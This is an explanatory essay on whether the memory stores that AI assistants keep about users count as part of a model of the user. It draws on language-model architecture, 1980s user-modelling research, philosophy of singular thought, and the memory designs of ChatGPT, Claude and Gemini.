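# Do external memory stores in AI assistants count as part of a model of the user?

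## The places where an assistant can hold information about a user

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude produce replies with a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text. Many also keep records about each user that outlast a conversation, including single facts, written descriptions of the person, and searchable copies of past chats. People disagree about whether these records are part of the assistant's model of the user or only supply text from which the language model forms a new picture of the user each time.

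Suppose a user mentions in March, while asking about restaurants, that she has a gluten allergy. In June she asks the same assistant for a week of dinner recipes without mentioning the allergy, and it gives her recipes without wheat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, an announcement of August 2026, has almost this example, but the user must first switch on memory for sensitive topics because Claude stores no health information by default. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* lists dietary preferences among the details that a user can ask ChatGPT to remember. The information about her allergy had to be held somewhere between March and June, even if she never opened the assistant in that time. The candidates are the language model's weights, its activations, and a memory store outside the network.

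### The language model and the assistant around it

The language model is the network that produces the replies. The assistant is the whole product: the network, the developer's instructions, the memory store, and the software that joins them. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), makes a similar distinction, describing an agent as a language model plus a "harness". The harness is ordinary computer code that assembles the network's input, handles its output, calls other programs, and keeps track of the current state.

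On its own, a language model retains nothing from one request to the next. Van Duijn and colleagues describe it as a function, *f*(*p*) → *a*, which takes a prompt *p* and gives an answer *a*. Answering does not change the function, which has no variable in which a history could build up. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Conversation state*, describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's documentation states that programmers must, by default, send the full conversation history with every request.

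When a user sends her fifth message in a chat, the software sends the network that message along with the four earlier messages and their replies, and the network processes all of it. The text the network receives for a given reply is its context. If she mentioned an allergy in her first message, a dessert suggestion after the fifth can allow for it because the first message is still in the context. A new conversation starts with a new context, which doesn't include her earlier messages unless some part of the assistant adds them.

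### Weights

The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the network turns input into output. A large model has billions of them. They last as long as the developer keeps that version of the model in service. Normally only the developer can change them, and the same weights serve every user.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, call information held in a model's weights parametric memory. They count a fact as parametric if the model still recalls it with retrieval, tools and anything saved from earlier sessions switched off. Language models can recall many public facts under these conditions, but they would not recall the gluten allergy, because the March conversation did not change the weights.

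The allergy could still end up in a model's weights through training. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user leaves a setting on, so the remark from March might enter a later model's training data. That model would be unlikely to recall it. Zhang and colleagues note that models are most likely to memorize passages verbatim when they recur often in the training data, and one person's remark about bread does not. Any trace it left would also be in weights shared by all users, with nothing linking it to her account.

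A developer could instead give each user some weights of their own. The 2025 survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* describes the main technique, adapters, which are small modules of extra parameters attached to a base model whose own weights stay frozen. With one adapter per user, part of the network would differ from person to person, and the developer could detach that part later. Van Duijn and colleagues judge that for most applications, retraining is too slow to keep pace with a conversation. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* that memory inside the network has limited capacity and is hard to update. The memory features that OpenAI and Anthropic document for ChatGPT and Claude use written records.

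### Activations

Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns a context into a reply. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer uses its weights to turn the previous layer's numbers into new ones, and the last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Because activations depend on the context, they differ between users and between two messages from the same user. Nobody edits them directly in ordinary use, but a user changes them by typing something else, and a developer can change them by altering the instructions or records in the context.

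Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of internal state by describing the weights as "what is knowable on call" and the activations as "what is currently called".

Most activations have no use after the reply is finished. The software does save some intermediate results in a key-value cache, so that the network doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text for every new token. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey that compares these systems with human memory, treats this cache as the main practical form of a language model's working memory. Some of these saved results can last beyond a single reply. OpenAI's *Create a conversation* gives programmers settings of 30 minutes and 12 hours for a reusable opening section of a prompt, which is long enough for an afternoon's work but too short for conversations months apart.

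Activations are short-lived in the usual design, but researchers have built systems that keep latent information for longer. *MemDefrag* (2026) lists several, including MemoryLLM and M+, under long-term latent memory, meaning information that persists in the network's own numerical form and never becomes readable text. A future assistant could therefore keep a user's latent states for months.

### The memory store

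In the usual design, the memory store keeps the information about the allergy from March to June. The store is a collection of records that the company keeps outside the weights under the user's account. In March, the assistant wrote a line such as "has a gluten allergy". The line belongs to her account alone and stays until the user, the company or the assistant's own software deletes or rewrites it. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* warns that deleting a chat leaves the memory entries made from it in place, and OpenAI gives a similar warning about saved memories.

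A line on a server has no effect on a reply until something puts it in front of the language model. That step is retrieval, which selects records and places them in the context. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) gives a formula for the arrangement, which in a simpler notation comes to this:

$$\text{reply} \sim f_\theta\big(x \oplus R(M, q)\big)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the language model with weights $\theta$, and $x$ is the input that the software prepares from the current request (here, the one for recipes) and anything else it is tracking. $M$ is the memory store at that moment, $q$ is a query, and $R$ retrieves the records that match the query. The sign $\oplus$ joins the two parts, most simply by pasting one text after the other.

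In June, the request for dinners produces a query about food, and $R$ returns the line about gluten. The network computes its activations from that line and the request together, and produces recipes without wheat. Another user could send the same words to the same network and get a recipe for couscous, because the two users share $\theta$ but not $M$. The formula also shows that the stored line has no effect if $R$ returns nothing about the allergy, since the network then responds as it would if nobody had written the line down. This can happen because ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, does not search a user's history for every response.

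All three places contributed to the June recipes. The store kept a record of the allergy for three months, the activations carried that information from the June context into the reply, and the weights supplied the fact that couscous is made from wheat.

The retrieved line is hard to classify because it is briefly both a record in the store and part of the context. Zhang and colleagues call this a "dual identity" and report that researchers have not agreed whether retrieved documents are external or contextual memory. They advise looking first at where the text came from, and they count an outside store as memory only when its contents enter generation and reproducibly affect the output. This is a workable rule for what to call memory, but it leaves open whether that memory is also a model of the user.

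### Two meanings of "model"

In the phrase "the model's model of the user", the first "model" is the language model, a network that serves millions of people. The second is a representation of one of those people, like a doctor's picture of a particular patient, which may be good or poor. A user model is whatever in a system represents one particular user and guides how the system treats her. The dispute is partly about what exactly qualifies as one.

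Whether the store counts as part of the user model depends partly on whose model it is. If it has to be the *language model's*, it can hardly be anywhere but in the weights and activations, but if it can be the *assistant's*, the store is a candidate too. The literature uses both senses. Xu and colleagues write that profiles, meaning synthesised descriptions of a user, shape "the agent's internal model of the user", which seems to mean something inside the network. Yet in their formal account, an agent's internal state includes retrieved memory, and the user's preferences can be either part of that state or a signal outside it on which the agent conditions its actions. When they discuss memory, they use "internal" for what the language model's parameters, caches and hidden states hold, and "external" for the store. By these definitions, the line about gluten, once retrieved, is internal to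 the agent but came from a memory external to the language model. People who disagree about whether the user model is "internal" may therefore be arguing about different boundaries without noticing.

### Three answers

A period when no conversation is running is a useful test case for whether the memory store is part of the assistant's user model.

One answer is that the store is part of the user model. On this view, the assistant has a model of her that night, though perhaps an incomplete one, and the line about gluten is part of it.

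A rival answer is that the store holds only evidence. On this view, there is text about her on a server on the night in May, but no user model. The language model builds one in its activations in June, when the text enters the context, and that user model lapses when the processing ends. The record is roughly like a patient's chart, and the user model is like the doctor's picture of the patient. The title of *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) expresses a related view of AI agents' memory in general.

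One could also say that the user model belongs to the whole system, made up of the store, the retrieval software and the language model, rather than to any one part. In a textbook, Van Duijn and colleagues reason this way about an agent's model of its physical surroundings. If an agent keeps an explicit map or a file of notes and consults it when needed, its world model is "a property of the system rather than the model". The textbook also refers to the extended-mind thesis from philosophy, which holds that a notebook someone reliably consults can be part of that person's mind.

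The three views differ on what happens when a user moves her records to another product. Anthropic offers an experimental feature for exporting Claude's memory to other AI services. Suppose the user exports everything, including the line about gluten, and loads it into a competitor's assistant. If the store is part of the user model, she has moved part of that model. If the store is evidence, she has given the new assistant information it can use to form its own model of her. If the user model belongs to the whole system, no user model has moved, and the competitor's assistant now has a different one based partly on the same records.

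Whether stored records count as part of the user model affects what a company may say its product knows about someone. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 post about the background process that condenses past chats into memory, tells users that a summary page highlights "what ChatGPT knows about you". Anthropic writes that Claude starts "from what it already knows about you". If the records are part of the user model, a page that displays them shows at least part of that model. If they are evidence, the page shows what the language model may receive but omits whatever the language model infers from it, such as that someone who asks for cheap gluten-free dinners for one probably lives alone. If the user model belongs to the whole system, the page shows only some of its parts, at best.

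How an auditor checks what an assistant holds about a person also depends on which view the auditor takes. If the store counts as part of the user model, the auditor opens the database. If the store is treated as evidence, the auditor examines the activations instead. This requires access to the weights, which, according to van Duijn and colleagues, restricts most such research to small models. If the user model is located in the whole system, the auditor runs the complete assistant, with the person's records loaded and retrieval switched on, and observes how it treats that person.

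## Tests that a model of one particular person must pass

Whether the line about gluten is part of a user model depends on what a user model has to do. Computer scientists worked on this question between 1979 and 1989, while designing library programs, tutoring systems and advice systems that would treat users differently from one another. Their definitions predate language models, so none was meant to favour a side in the present dispute.

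### From the typical user to the individual

*User Modeling via Stereotypes* (Rich, 1979) distinguishes a model of a canonical user from models of individual users. A canonical model describes the typical user, and designers can build it into a program permanently. Many game-playing programs contain one, since they assume any opponent will make the best available move. An individual model describes one person, so the program must build it while running, from what that person says and does.

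Rich's own program, Grundy, recommended novels. A new user typed in a name and a few words of self-description, and some of these activated stereotypes, which are clusters of traits that tend to occur together. Grundy combined the stereotypes into a "user synopsis". Each entry had an attribute, a value, a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000, and a list of the reasons for the entry. When stereotypes gave conflicting values for a numerical trait, Grundy averaged them by confidence:

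$$v = \frac{\sum_i r_i v_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is the value that stereotype $i$ predicts and $r_i$ is its rating. For a woman who called herself a feminist and an intellectual, three stereotypes gave conflicting predictions about piety. Grundy assigned piety a value of −3, on a scale from −5 to 5, with a rating of only 423.

Grundy also corrected its guesses. In Rich's sample session, a user named John Greene described himself with words including "Jewish". Grundy inferred that he was politically liberal and interested in religion, and recommended a novel about a girl who almost becomes a nun. When he turned it down, Grundy asked about its reasons for the recommendation one by one until he said that he had no interest in the relationship of man to God. It then changed its entry for that interest. At the end of a session, Grundy saved its record of the user in a file and loaded it when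 the user came back, so one of the earliest individual user models was an external store.

Rich tested Grundy with 23 people. They said they might like 102 of the 141 novels that Grundy chose with the user model (72%), but only 54 of 114 novels picked at random (47%). The comparison probably overstates the model's benefit a little. For the random books, Rich also chose at random which features to describe, so part of the gap may come from better descriptions rather than better choices.

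An individual model can start as a canonical one. Rich (1983), in *Users are individuals*, proposed that a system start with what it knows about its users in general and revise this as one person uses it, until the model describes that person rather than the typical user.

### The definition that researchers adopted

Wahlster and Kobsa (1986), in *Dialogue-based user models*, proposed separate definitions of a user model and of the software that maintains it. Wahlster, in *Distinguishing User Models from Discourse Models* (1988), gave a joint version of both definitions. A user model is a knowledge source, a body of information that a program can consult, containing "explicit assumptions on all aspects of the user that may be relevant" to how the system conducts a dialogue. A user modelling component builds up this model, stores, updates and deletes its entries, keeps them consistent, and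 supplies the rest of the system with assumptions about the user.

Kass and Finin, in *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems* (1988), began with a looser definition, under which any knowledge about the user that improves the interaction counts, even if it is only implicit. They found this too weak because it gives every interactive program a user model. Even a compiler for the programming language FORTRAN embodies its designers' assumptions about programmers. They therefore concentrated on explicit models with four features:

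- The information about the person sits in a separate knowledge base and is not spread through the system.
- The language in which the system records it is expressive enough to support further inferences.
- It can describe classes of people as well as individuals.
- It is general enough to serve several purposes.

A year later, Kass and Finin (1989), in *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems*, extended Wahlster and Kobsa's definition from dialogue systems to all interactive systems. They used the four features to describe the models that interested them most, but did not require them of every user model.

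By these standards, an external store is a typical user model. The collection *User Models in Dialog Systems* describes GUMS, a separate service that maintained user models for other programs, which sent it whatever they learned about their users. It's less clear that activations count. They may carry a good deal of information about a user, but it isn't in a separate module, and nobody can read it without special tools. By contrast, the AI research organisation Transluce has since defined user models in terms of activations.

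Kass and Finin also offered a more abstract account, adapted from the computer scientist Brian Smith, which is fairer to both candidates. On this account, a model of a person consists of parts that outside observers naturally read as statements about that person and that also help cause the system's behaviour. Anyone can read the line about gluten, but it affects a reply only after retrieval. The activations affect every reply, but an observer needs something like a probe, a classifier trained to read an attribute from them, to find anything about gluten there.

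### Mr Jones's bonus

Wahlster argued that having information about a user is not enough for a user model. In his example, a company database lists Mr Jones's age as 32 and his bonus as 40. Mr Jones happens to be using the system, and when he types "What is my bonus?", it answers "40". The system has information about its user, but Wahlster thought nobody would want to say that it had answered from a user model.

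A stricter definition, which Wahlster attributed to Karen Sparck Jones, requires the system to use the information. Wahlster therefore added a rule to the database that anyone over 30 with a bonus above 35 has status 10. When Mr Jones asks for his status, the system applies the rule to his age and bonus and answers "10". Wahlster still denied that the system had a user model, even though it had used information about Mr Jones to work out something that his row did not contain.

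Wahlster relied on the reader's intuition for this verdict, but there is a good reason for it. The system would also answer "40" if a payroll clerk asked for Mr Jones's bonus. The row is the subject of the conversation and doesn't affect how the system treats the person it is talking to. By contrast, a system that switched to larger type because of Mr Jones's age would be adapting to him.

The same stored line can fall on either side of this distinction, depending on how the assistant uses it. If the user asks, "What allergies have I told you about?" and the assistant reads the line back, she is in Mr Jones's position. If she asks for a week of dinners and the assistant leaves out couscous, the line has shaped how it treats her. The example therefore rules out only one use of a record, and a record used in another way might still belong to a user model.

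Contributing to a reply does not make something part of the user model either. Schuster argued that a system can take its record of the conversation into account only if that record is part of the user model. Wahlster compared this to arguing that a tomato must be part of the cheese because both go into a pizza. Morik, in *Discourse Models, Dialog Memories, and User Models*, objected that by Schuster's reasoning the system's grammar would also be part of the user model, since the system needs it to produce sentences. The same objection applies to assistants. The fact that couscous contains wheat helped produce the June recipes, but it is not part of a model of this user.

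### Facts that support predictions

In *Realism about user modelling*, Sparck Jones (1989) held that individual items of information, "or a collection of these, do not constitute a model". She said the items must relate to one another, or to general knowledge elsewhere in the system, in a way that supports predictions the system can act on. She admitted this was not a very strong condition. In a medical system, the relations might be causal links between symptoms, whereas Grundy's categories assumed no strong causal links.

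The database's status rule relates Mr Jones's age to his bonus and yields something new, but his status is 10 because the rule defines it that way, so nothing he does could show the answer to be mistaken. A prediction about a person, however, can turn out to be wrong. If an assistant predicts that the user with the allergy will turn down a beer and she orders one, her order gives the assistant new information about either her or the beer.

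Sparck Jones was also pessimistic about how far such predictions could go. In one of her examples, a customer asks a travel system about going to Istanbul by train. He may want to save money, enjoy train journeys or dislike flying, and each reason calls for a different reply. She thought it might be safest just to list the trains. In another version of the example, the customer says he won't travel on a Sunday. The system could infer that he is religious, but it has no good reason to. A model that makes many predictions is therefore not necessarily good.

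### Five tests

These arguments suggest five tests for a model of one particular person. Below, the state $S$ is whatever the system holds about the user.

Persistence requires that $S$ survive from the end of one conversation to the start of the next, so that the user does not have to repeat the information.

Updating requires $S$ to change appropriately when new evidence arrives. In symbols,

$$S(t+1) = U\big(S(t),\, e(t)\big)$$

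where $e(t)$ is the new evidence about the user at time $t$ and $U$ is the rule for revising the state. The equation alone is easy to satisfy, since a program that pastes each message onto the end of a file has a rule $U$. The hard part is the word "appropriately". In an example from Wahlster, a traveller says that she doesn't want to travel with her children, then tells the system to forget that and says she does. A record of the conversation should keep both remarks, but a model of her wishes should keep only the current one.

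The rule may also have to distinguish a change in the person from a change in what the system knows, as Sparck Jones did. If the user outgrew her allergy in May, the March entry was true when the assistant wrote it, but if a doctor finds that she never had one, the entry was always false. The assistant should suggest the same dinners in June in both cases, but the difference matters if she asks what made her ill in April.

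A model must also be about this person and not a type of person, a requirement that can be called individuality. It should still be about her when some of its contents are false, and not about a stranger who happens to fit those contents better.

To pass the prediction test, $S$ combined with the system's general knowledge must support expectations about the user that are not stated in any record and could turn out to be wrong.

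Finally, $S$ must guide behaviour. With the request and everything else held fixed, a relevant difference in $S$ should make a difference to how the system treats the user:

$$P(\text{reply} \mid q, S) \neq P(\text{reply} \mid q, S')$$

for some request $q$ to which the difference between $S$ and $S'$ is relevant. Mr Jones's row satisfies this inequality, because changing his bonus changes the answer. The test therefore needs the further condition that $S$ affect how the system adapts to the user, beyond supplying a value that the user asked for.

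### Two users with the same profile

Individuality is the least familiar of these requirements and the one philosophers have studied most closely. They distinguish thinking of a particular individual from thinking of whoever fits a description. In *Mental Files and Singular Thought*, Goodman and Genone call thoughts about Barack Obama singular and thoughts about the 44th president of the United States, whoever that may be, descriptive.

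One popular theory explains singular thought by mental files, which are clusters of information that a thinker stores together, presuming that all of it is true of one thing. A file can survive changes and mistakes in its contents. According to Recanati (2013), in *Empty Singular Terms in the Mental-File Framework*, what a file refers to depends on where its information comes from, not on what the information describes. Someone who doesn't realise that Cicero and Tully are the same man might have a file for each name, with both files containing only the information that he was a Roman orator.

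Recanati's theory is about human minds, but it fits a memory store well. Suppose that Ana and Beth have never met and have identical profiles. Each is a vegetarian nurse in Leeds who likes short answers. The text describes both women equally well, so it can't determine which copy is about Ana and which is about Beth. On Recanati's theory, Ana's profile is about Ana because its information came from her, through her account. If Beth starts eating fish, only Beth's profile should change. If an error turns Ana into a doctor, the profile is still about Ana, not some actual doctor in Leeds.

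If Ana and Beth send the same request and their contexts, including the profile, are identical, the network computes the same activations for both. The contents of those activations cannot show which woman the reply is for. A supporter of the internal-only view could answer that there are two separate computations, one caused by Ana's records and the other by Beth's. That is a fair use of Recanati's theory, but it means that what makes the activations about Ana lies outside the network, in the chain that leads back to her through the store and the account. Even so, this chain need not be part of the model, just as Cicero is not part of a historian's mind.

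The philosopher Gareth Evans held that thinking about an object requires more than a causal chain. Sainsbury (2025) explains in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names* that Evans accepted what he called Russell's Principle, that to think about an object one must be able to distinguish it from all other things. For a statue, this could mean knowing where it is at a given time. In Evans's example, a blindfolded speaker points towards several people and says something about "that person". The words may refer to whoever the finger points at, but Evans suggested that the speaker is not thinking of anyone in particular.

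An assistant with only an account number and a few common traits may be in a similar position. The number distinguishes Ana's account from all others, but the assistant may be unable to tell Ana from someone else using her computer. On a strict reading of Evans, her profile might fail the individuality test.

Sainsbury thinks that Evans demands too much. Students who first hear of David Hume in a lecture can think and ask questions about him, although they could hardly distinguish him from other philosophers of his century. Tyler Burge, quoted in Grush's *Understanding Evans*, also calls Evans's requirements "hardly self-evident". If learning a name is enough to think about its bearer, an account label reliably linked to Ana should be enough for a profile to be about her. This seems the more reasonable standard for software.

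### One account shared by two people

The link between a profile and one person fails when two people share an account. Suppose Carla has a gluten allergy and her husband Dev is training for a marathon. The assistant condenses their chats into a profile of a marathon runner with a gluten allergy and suggests a gluten-free breakfast for race day, which neither of them needs. Goodman and Genone describe the inference behind this mistake. If two facts are in the same file, a thinker can conclude that one thing has both properties without checking that the facts concern the same thing.

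It is unclear whom this profile is about. *On Causal Theories of Proper Names* (Yang, 2017) reports Evans's view that a name refers to the dominant source of the information associated with it. By analogy, if nine tenths of the chats were Carla's, the profile would be a model of Carla with some errors about running. If the couple used the account equally, the profile would have no dominant source and would not be a model of either of them. Yang argues that Evans's theory gives unintuitive results when the information comes from the wrong source, so even the nine-tenths case is open to dispute.

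Repairing the profile would mean splitting it into two, one for each spouse. This is easier if the assistant kept the original chats, since the messages about gluten and the messages about training may differ in style or mention the other spouse. Grundy's lists of reasons would also help. If the profile has lost its sources, the software has little evidence of which spouse each entry describes.

Even an account with a single user can involve more than one person. Sparck Jones separated the "agent", who operates the system, from the "patient", whom the system makes decisions about. Her main example is a benefits clerk who types in the details of an elderly woman. Similarly, if a father asks an assistant for recipes for his coeliac daughter, he is the agent and she is the patient. An assistant that records "coeliac" as a fact about him has confused the two roles. Sparck Jones observed that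 a system that keeps everything about one human in a single model must first be able to tell that two people are involved.

### A database row, a chat log and a profile

The five tests separate three kinds of record a company might hold about a customer. The table assumes that each record belongs to one person and that the company keeps it.

| Test | Customer database row | Raw chat log | Synthesised profile |
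|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Updating | Passes for its fixed fields, if someone edits them | Fails alone: it grows, but old remarks stay as they were | Passes if the software revises it correctly |
| Individuality | Passes through the customer number | Passes through the account | Passes through the account |
| Prediction | Fails alone | Fails alone: something must interpret it | Passes in part: it states general traits, and the language model draws further conclusions |
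| Guiding behaviour | Fails if the system only reads values back | Passes only when retrieval supplies relevant passages | Passes when the software places it in the context |

The log fails at updating because its purpose is to record what was said. Wahlster called this kind of record a discourse model and compared it to an annotated trace of the conversation. It need not be logically consistent, since it remains true that the traveller made her first remark even after she took it back. Morik was more willing to let discourse models and user models overlap. She argued that a memory of the dialogue can count as part of the user model because it represents what the user knows from the conversation. But she held that a user model also covers things nobody said, such as what a dentist expects of a patient who has not yet spoken.

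The profile comes closest to passing, but most of the tests it passes also depend on other parts of the assistant. How well those parts work in practice has to be measured.

### Which tests are in dispute

Persistence is the most contested test, and it matters most for activations, which normally fail it. Several early researchers did not require it. Morik described a post office clerk who adapts to each customer and forgets them right after. The clerk surely has some model of the customer, though only for a few minutes. Rich allowed for short-term user models, and Sparck Jones saw no essential difference between long-term modelling and modelling within a single session. Their reasoning suggests that persistence is a test for a *lasting* model of a user, not every user model. It would still be fair to apply it to an assistant that is supposed to remember an allergy from March to June, which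 the forgetful clerk could not do.

The dispute over updating is about which part of the system must do it. Kass and Finin accepted static user models, which do not change during an interaction. Wahlster and Kobsa made revision the job of the user modelling component, so a profile can meet their definition even if other software has to rewrite it. Someone who thinks a model must revise itself would have to count that software as part of the model.

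Prediction raises a similar problem. Kass and Finin distinguished the descriptive use of a user model, in which the rest of the system consults it as a database, from the prescriptive use, in which the system uses it to simulate the user. The hotel-booking program HAM-ANS, for example, ran a planned short reply through its own language-analysis software to check that the user would not find it ambiguous. A stored profile can serve as a database, but it cannot simulate anyone without a language model to process it. The store can meet Sparck Jones's condition more easily, since she allowed the relations that support predictions to depend on general knowledge held elsewhere in the system.

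Goodman and Genone report that philosophers have not settled how much discrimination singular thought (thought about one particular individual) requires, whether "file" should be taken literally, or whether files explain singular thought at all. Jeff King, a contributor to their volume, thinks files may help explain how information clusters together but not what makes a thought singular. These doubts matter less for a memory store than for a human mind, because a memory store really does contain labeled files.

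Nearly everyone agrees that a user model must guide behaviour, but it is less clear whether information counts as part of the model while it is not guiding behaviour. Wahlster and Kobsa's definition covers assumptions that "may be relevant" to the dialogue, so a stored line about gluten could qualify on a night in May when nobody is using the assistant. Kass and Finin's version of Smith's hypothesis requires the parts of a model to play a causal role in the system's behaviour. The line meets that requirement in May if it is enough that it would play such a role when needed, but if it must be playing the role now, it does not qualify until retrieval adds it to the language model's input in June.

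## How stored records survive between conversations

Whether anything about the gluten allergy lasts from March to June depends on which assistant the user uses and how its memory worked at the time. ChatGPT has had three memory designs since 2024, and Anthropic and Google have changed their assistants' memory too.

### ChatGPT's three designs

OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024 and launched it that April as a list of saved memories. ChatGPT added to the list only during a conversation. OpenAI said in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details itself, such as a toddler's love of jellyfish, which it could later use for her birthday card. In practice, the list depended on strong cues, such as OpenAI's example of a user writing, "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July."

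OpenAI also steered ChatGPT away from saving health details unless the user explicitly asked. A user's passing remark about gluten while choosing a restaurant would therefore probably not have been saved. If she had asked ChatGPT to remember it, the entry would have stayed on the list until she deleted it, and later chats could have used it.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which collects useful details from past chats without being asked. Saved memories still stayed until the user deleted them, but the details from past chats could change as ChatGPT updated what it kept. ChatGPT may add relevant information from past conversations to a new one. OpenAI compares this to custom instructions, the notes a user writes for all her chats.

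How long a detail lasted could also depend on the user's subscription. In June 2025, free users received a lighter version that drew on recent conversations and provided only short-term continuity, so an allergy mentioned in March might no longer have been available in June. OpenAI advised users to put anything ChatGPT should always remember in the saved list.

The current design, which the technology news site Thurrott dates to 4 June 2026, makes dreaming the main system. Dreaming is a background process that combines information from many conversations into what OpenAI calls a memory state, and revises it as new chats arrive and time passes. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's memory can also use files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT looks for relevant context when it is likely to improve a reply. Users can review and correct a summary of the memory state, but the summary is incomplete.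 Some users can switch back to the older list.

OpenAI tested how well each design carries facts forward. In its example, a diver asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and a good reply has to use the camera and lights that the diver described in earlier chats. According to an article on the site Glasp, success on the company's factual-recall test rose from 41.5% with the saved memories of 2024 to 82.8% with the 2026 design. The score doesn't show how many failures occurred because ChatGPT never stored a fact, and how many occurred because the fact persisted but ChatGPT didn't retrieve it or didn't use it.

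### Claude and Gemini

Claude's memory has developed in nearly the opposite direction. In August 2025, Claude kept no profile of the user. duncan.dev's *How Claude’s memory works* quotes an analysis by Shlok Khemani, who found that every conversation started without any memory of earlier ones. If the user asked about an earlier chat, Claude searched the raw transcripts.

A month later, Anthropic gave business customers automatic memory, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025). In what Anthropic now calls the legacy design, Claude writes a synthesis of the user's chats in the background, updates it every 24 hours, and uses it as context for every new conversation outside a project. Some Enterprise customers still have this version, but in August 2026 Anthropic replaced it for other users with short topic files that Claude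 writes during the chat. Anthropic says that if a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation has the new date. OpenAI made the opposite change, from notes taken during a chat to background synthesis.

Gemini, Google's assistant, carries information between conversations in several ways. Users can enter facts and instructions, such as "Always give me vegetarian recipes," in a settings page or ask Gemini to remember them (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). Gemini began using relevant past chats in February 2025 (Citron, 2025, *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*). It now also generates "personalised insights" from those chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Saved instructions stay until users delete them, but Google deletes the chats themselves after 18 months unless users choose another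 period.

With the user's permission, Gemini can retrieve information from Gmail, Google Photos and other services. Venkatachary (2026) explains in *Building Personal Intelligence* that a user's emails and photos alone often exceed the million tokens Gemini 3 can take in by orders of magnitude. Google's software therefore selects and condenses pieces of them for each request, a technique the company calls context packing. Most of what Google holds about a user does not reach the language model for any given reply.

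### Facts, transcripts and profiles

These products use explicit facts, searchable past chats and synthesised profiles. All three can last for months, but they don't all preserve the same information.

An entry such as "has a gluten allergy" is already a claim about the user. The language model must still infer whether she can eat couscous, but not whether she has the allergy. The entry is an explicit assumption about her by Wahlster and Kobsa's definition, so a very small representation of her persists between conversations.

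A transcript preserves what a user said, which may be less direct than a stored fact. Suppose a user wrote in March, "Not the bakery, I'd be ill for days." Under Claude's design of August 2025, the language model would not have drawn any lasting conclusion from this remark. It would have had to find the remark in June and interpret it then, so only material for a user model persisted. The distinction between that material and a user model is less sharp if she wrote "I have a gluten allergy", although a transcript, unlike a list of facts, should keep that sentence even if she took it back.

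A synthesised profile can contain conclusions that the user never stated, drawn from chats weeks apart. This complicates the example of the night in May when she isn't using the assistant, because a background process may be rewriting the description of her at that time. A defender of the internal-only view can reply that the network builds a user model in its activations, writes some text, and then loses the model. But the conclusions are still in the text in June, so the network doesn't have to draw them from the chats again.

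Users can't always tell how long a profile shown on a screen has existed. Google introduced a Memory summary page for Gemini in November 2026, and Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, found that Gemini generates the summary when the user opens the page. Ellis had told Gemini in Afrikaans about having two cats, and the page showed this in English. Gemini may have stored the information in English or translated an Afrikaans entry for the page. However, Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reports that users can edit the details and view a history of changes, so at least some of the description must last between visits.

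### Deleting the chat behind a memory

Some records stop working when the user deletes the chat they came from, but others remain, which means they are more than pointers to that chat.

| Record | How the assistant writes it | If the user deletes the source chat |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memory | During a chat, on request or after a strong cue | It stays |
| ChatGPT synthesised memory | In the background, from many chats | It may stay until she also deletes the remembered item |
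| Claude legacy profile | In a synthesis updated every 24 hours | The chat's contribution drops out within 24 hours |
| Claude topic file | During a chat | It stays |
| Gemini insights | From chats in the user's activity log | Gemini stops using that chat to personalise replies |

Unlike Claude's legacy profile, a Claude topic file does not depend on the chats behind it, so the line about gluten can remain when nothing else in the account supports it. The line is then like a belief held by someone who has forgotten how they came to it. This makes it harder to say that the store holds only evidence, since the original evidence is gone. A supporter of that view could answer that a doctor's note is still evidence after the clinic has erased the recording of the appointment. That's fair, but the note is useful as evidence only because it describes the patient, so a record can be both evidence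 for one reader and a representation of a person.

Deleting the record itself may also leave some information behind. After Ellis told Gemini to remove the fact about the cats, it could no longer give the number of cats, but it could still report that Ellis had changed the summary about them. This was one trial on one account, and the source of the leftover information is unknown. It could have been the history of changes or the chats, which Google tells users to delete as well if they want Gemini to forget something.

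### Text that never reaches a reply

Companies also keep text about users that their assistants can't use in later conversations. Google stores a temporary Gemini chat with the user's account for 72 hours. Gemini can use the last 24 hours of the chat to continue it, but not to personalise another one. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic keeps incognito chats for at least 30 days, and the organisation's owners can export them, but Claude doesn't search them or add them to memory. If the user mentions her allergy in one of these chats, the text may remain stored after the conversation ends without giving the assistant a lasting model of her.

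A ChatGPT user can let a temporary chat draw on existing memories, so ChatGPT might take a saved allergy into account, but nothing she says there creates or updates a memory. If she later saves the chat, it becomes a regular one and can contribute to memory.

Google may keep Gemini chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even after the user deletes her own copy. It disconnects these chats from her account first. The sentence about gluten is still on file, but it fails the test of individuality because nothing links it to her for Gemini's purposes.

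A record can also be stored in the right account and never reach the language model. Venkatachary acknowledges that Gemini may not retrieve all the relevant information, so a summary of last month's activities may cover only a fraction of them. Whether such a record has persisted in a useful sense depends on why it stays unused. If the user has asked only about spreadsheets since March, the assistant has had no reason to retrieve the line about gluten, but a request for recipes would bring it back. That line has persisted, just as people remember things nobody asks them about. If the search would miss the line whatever she asked, it is effectively lost. A sensible test of persistence would therefore require that some ordinary request could still bring the record into the context.

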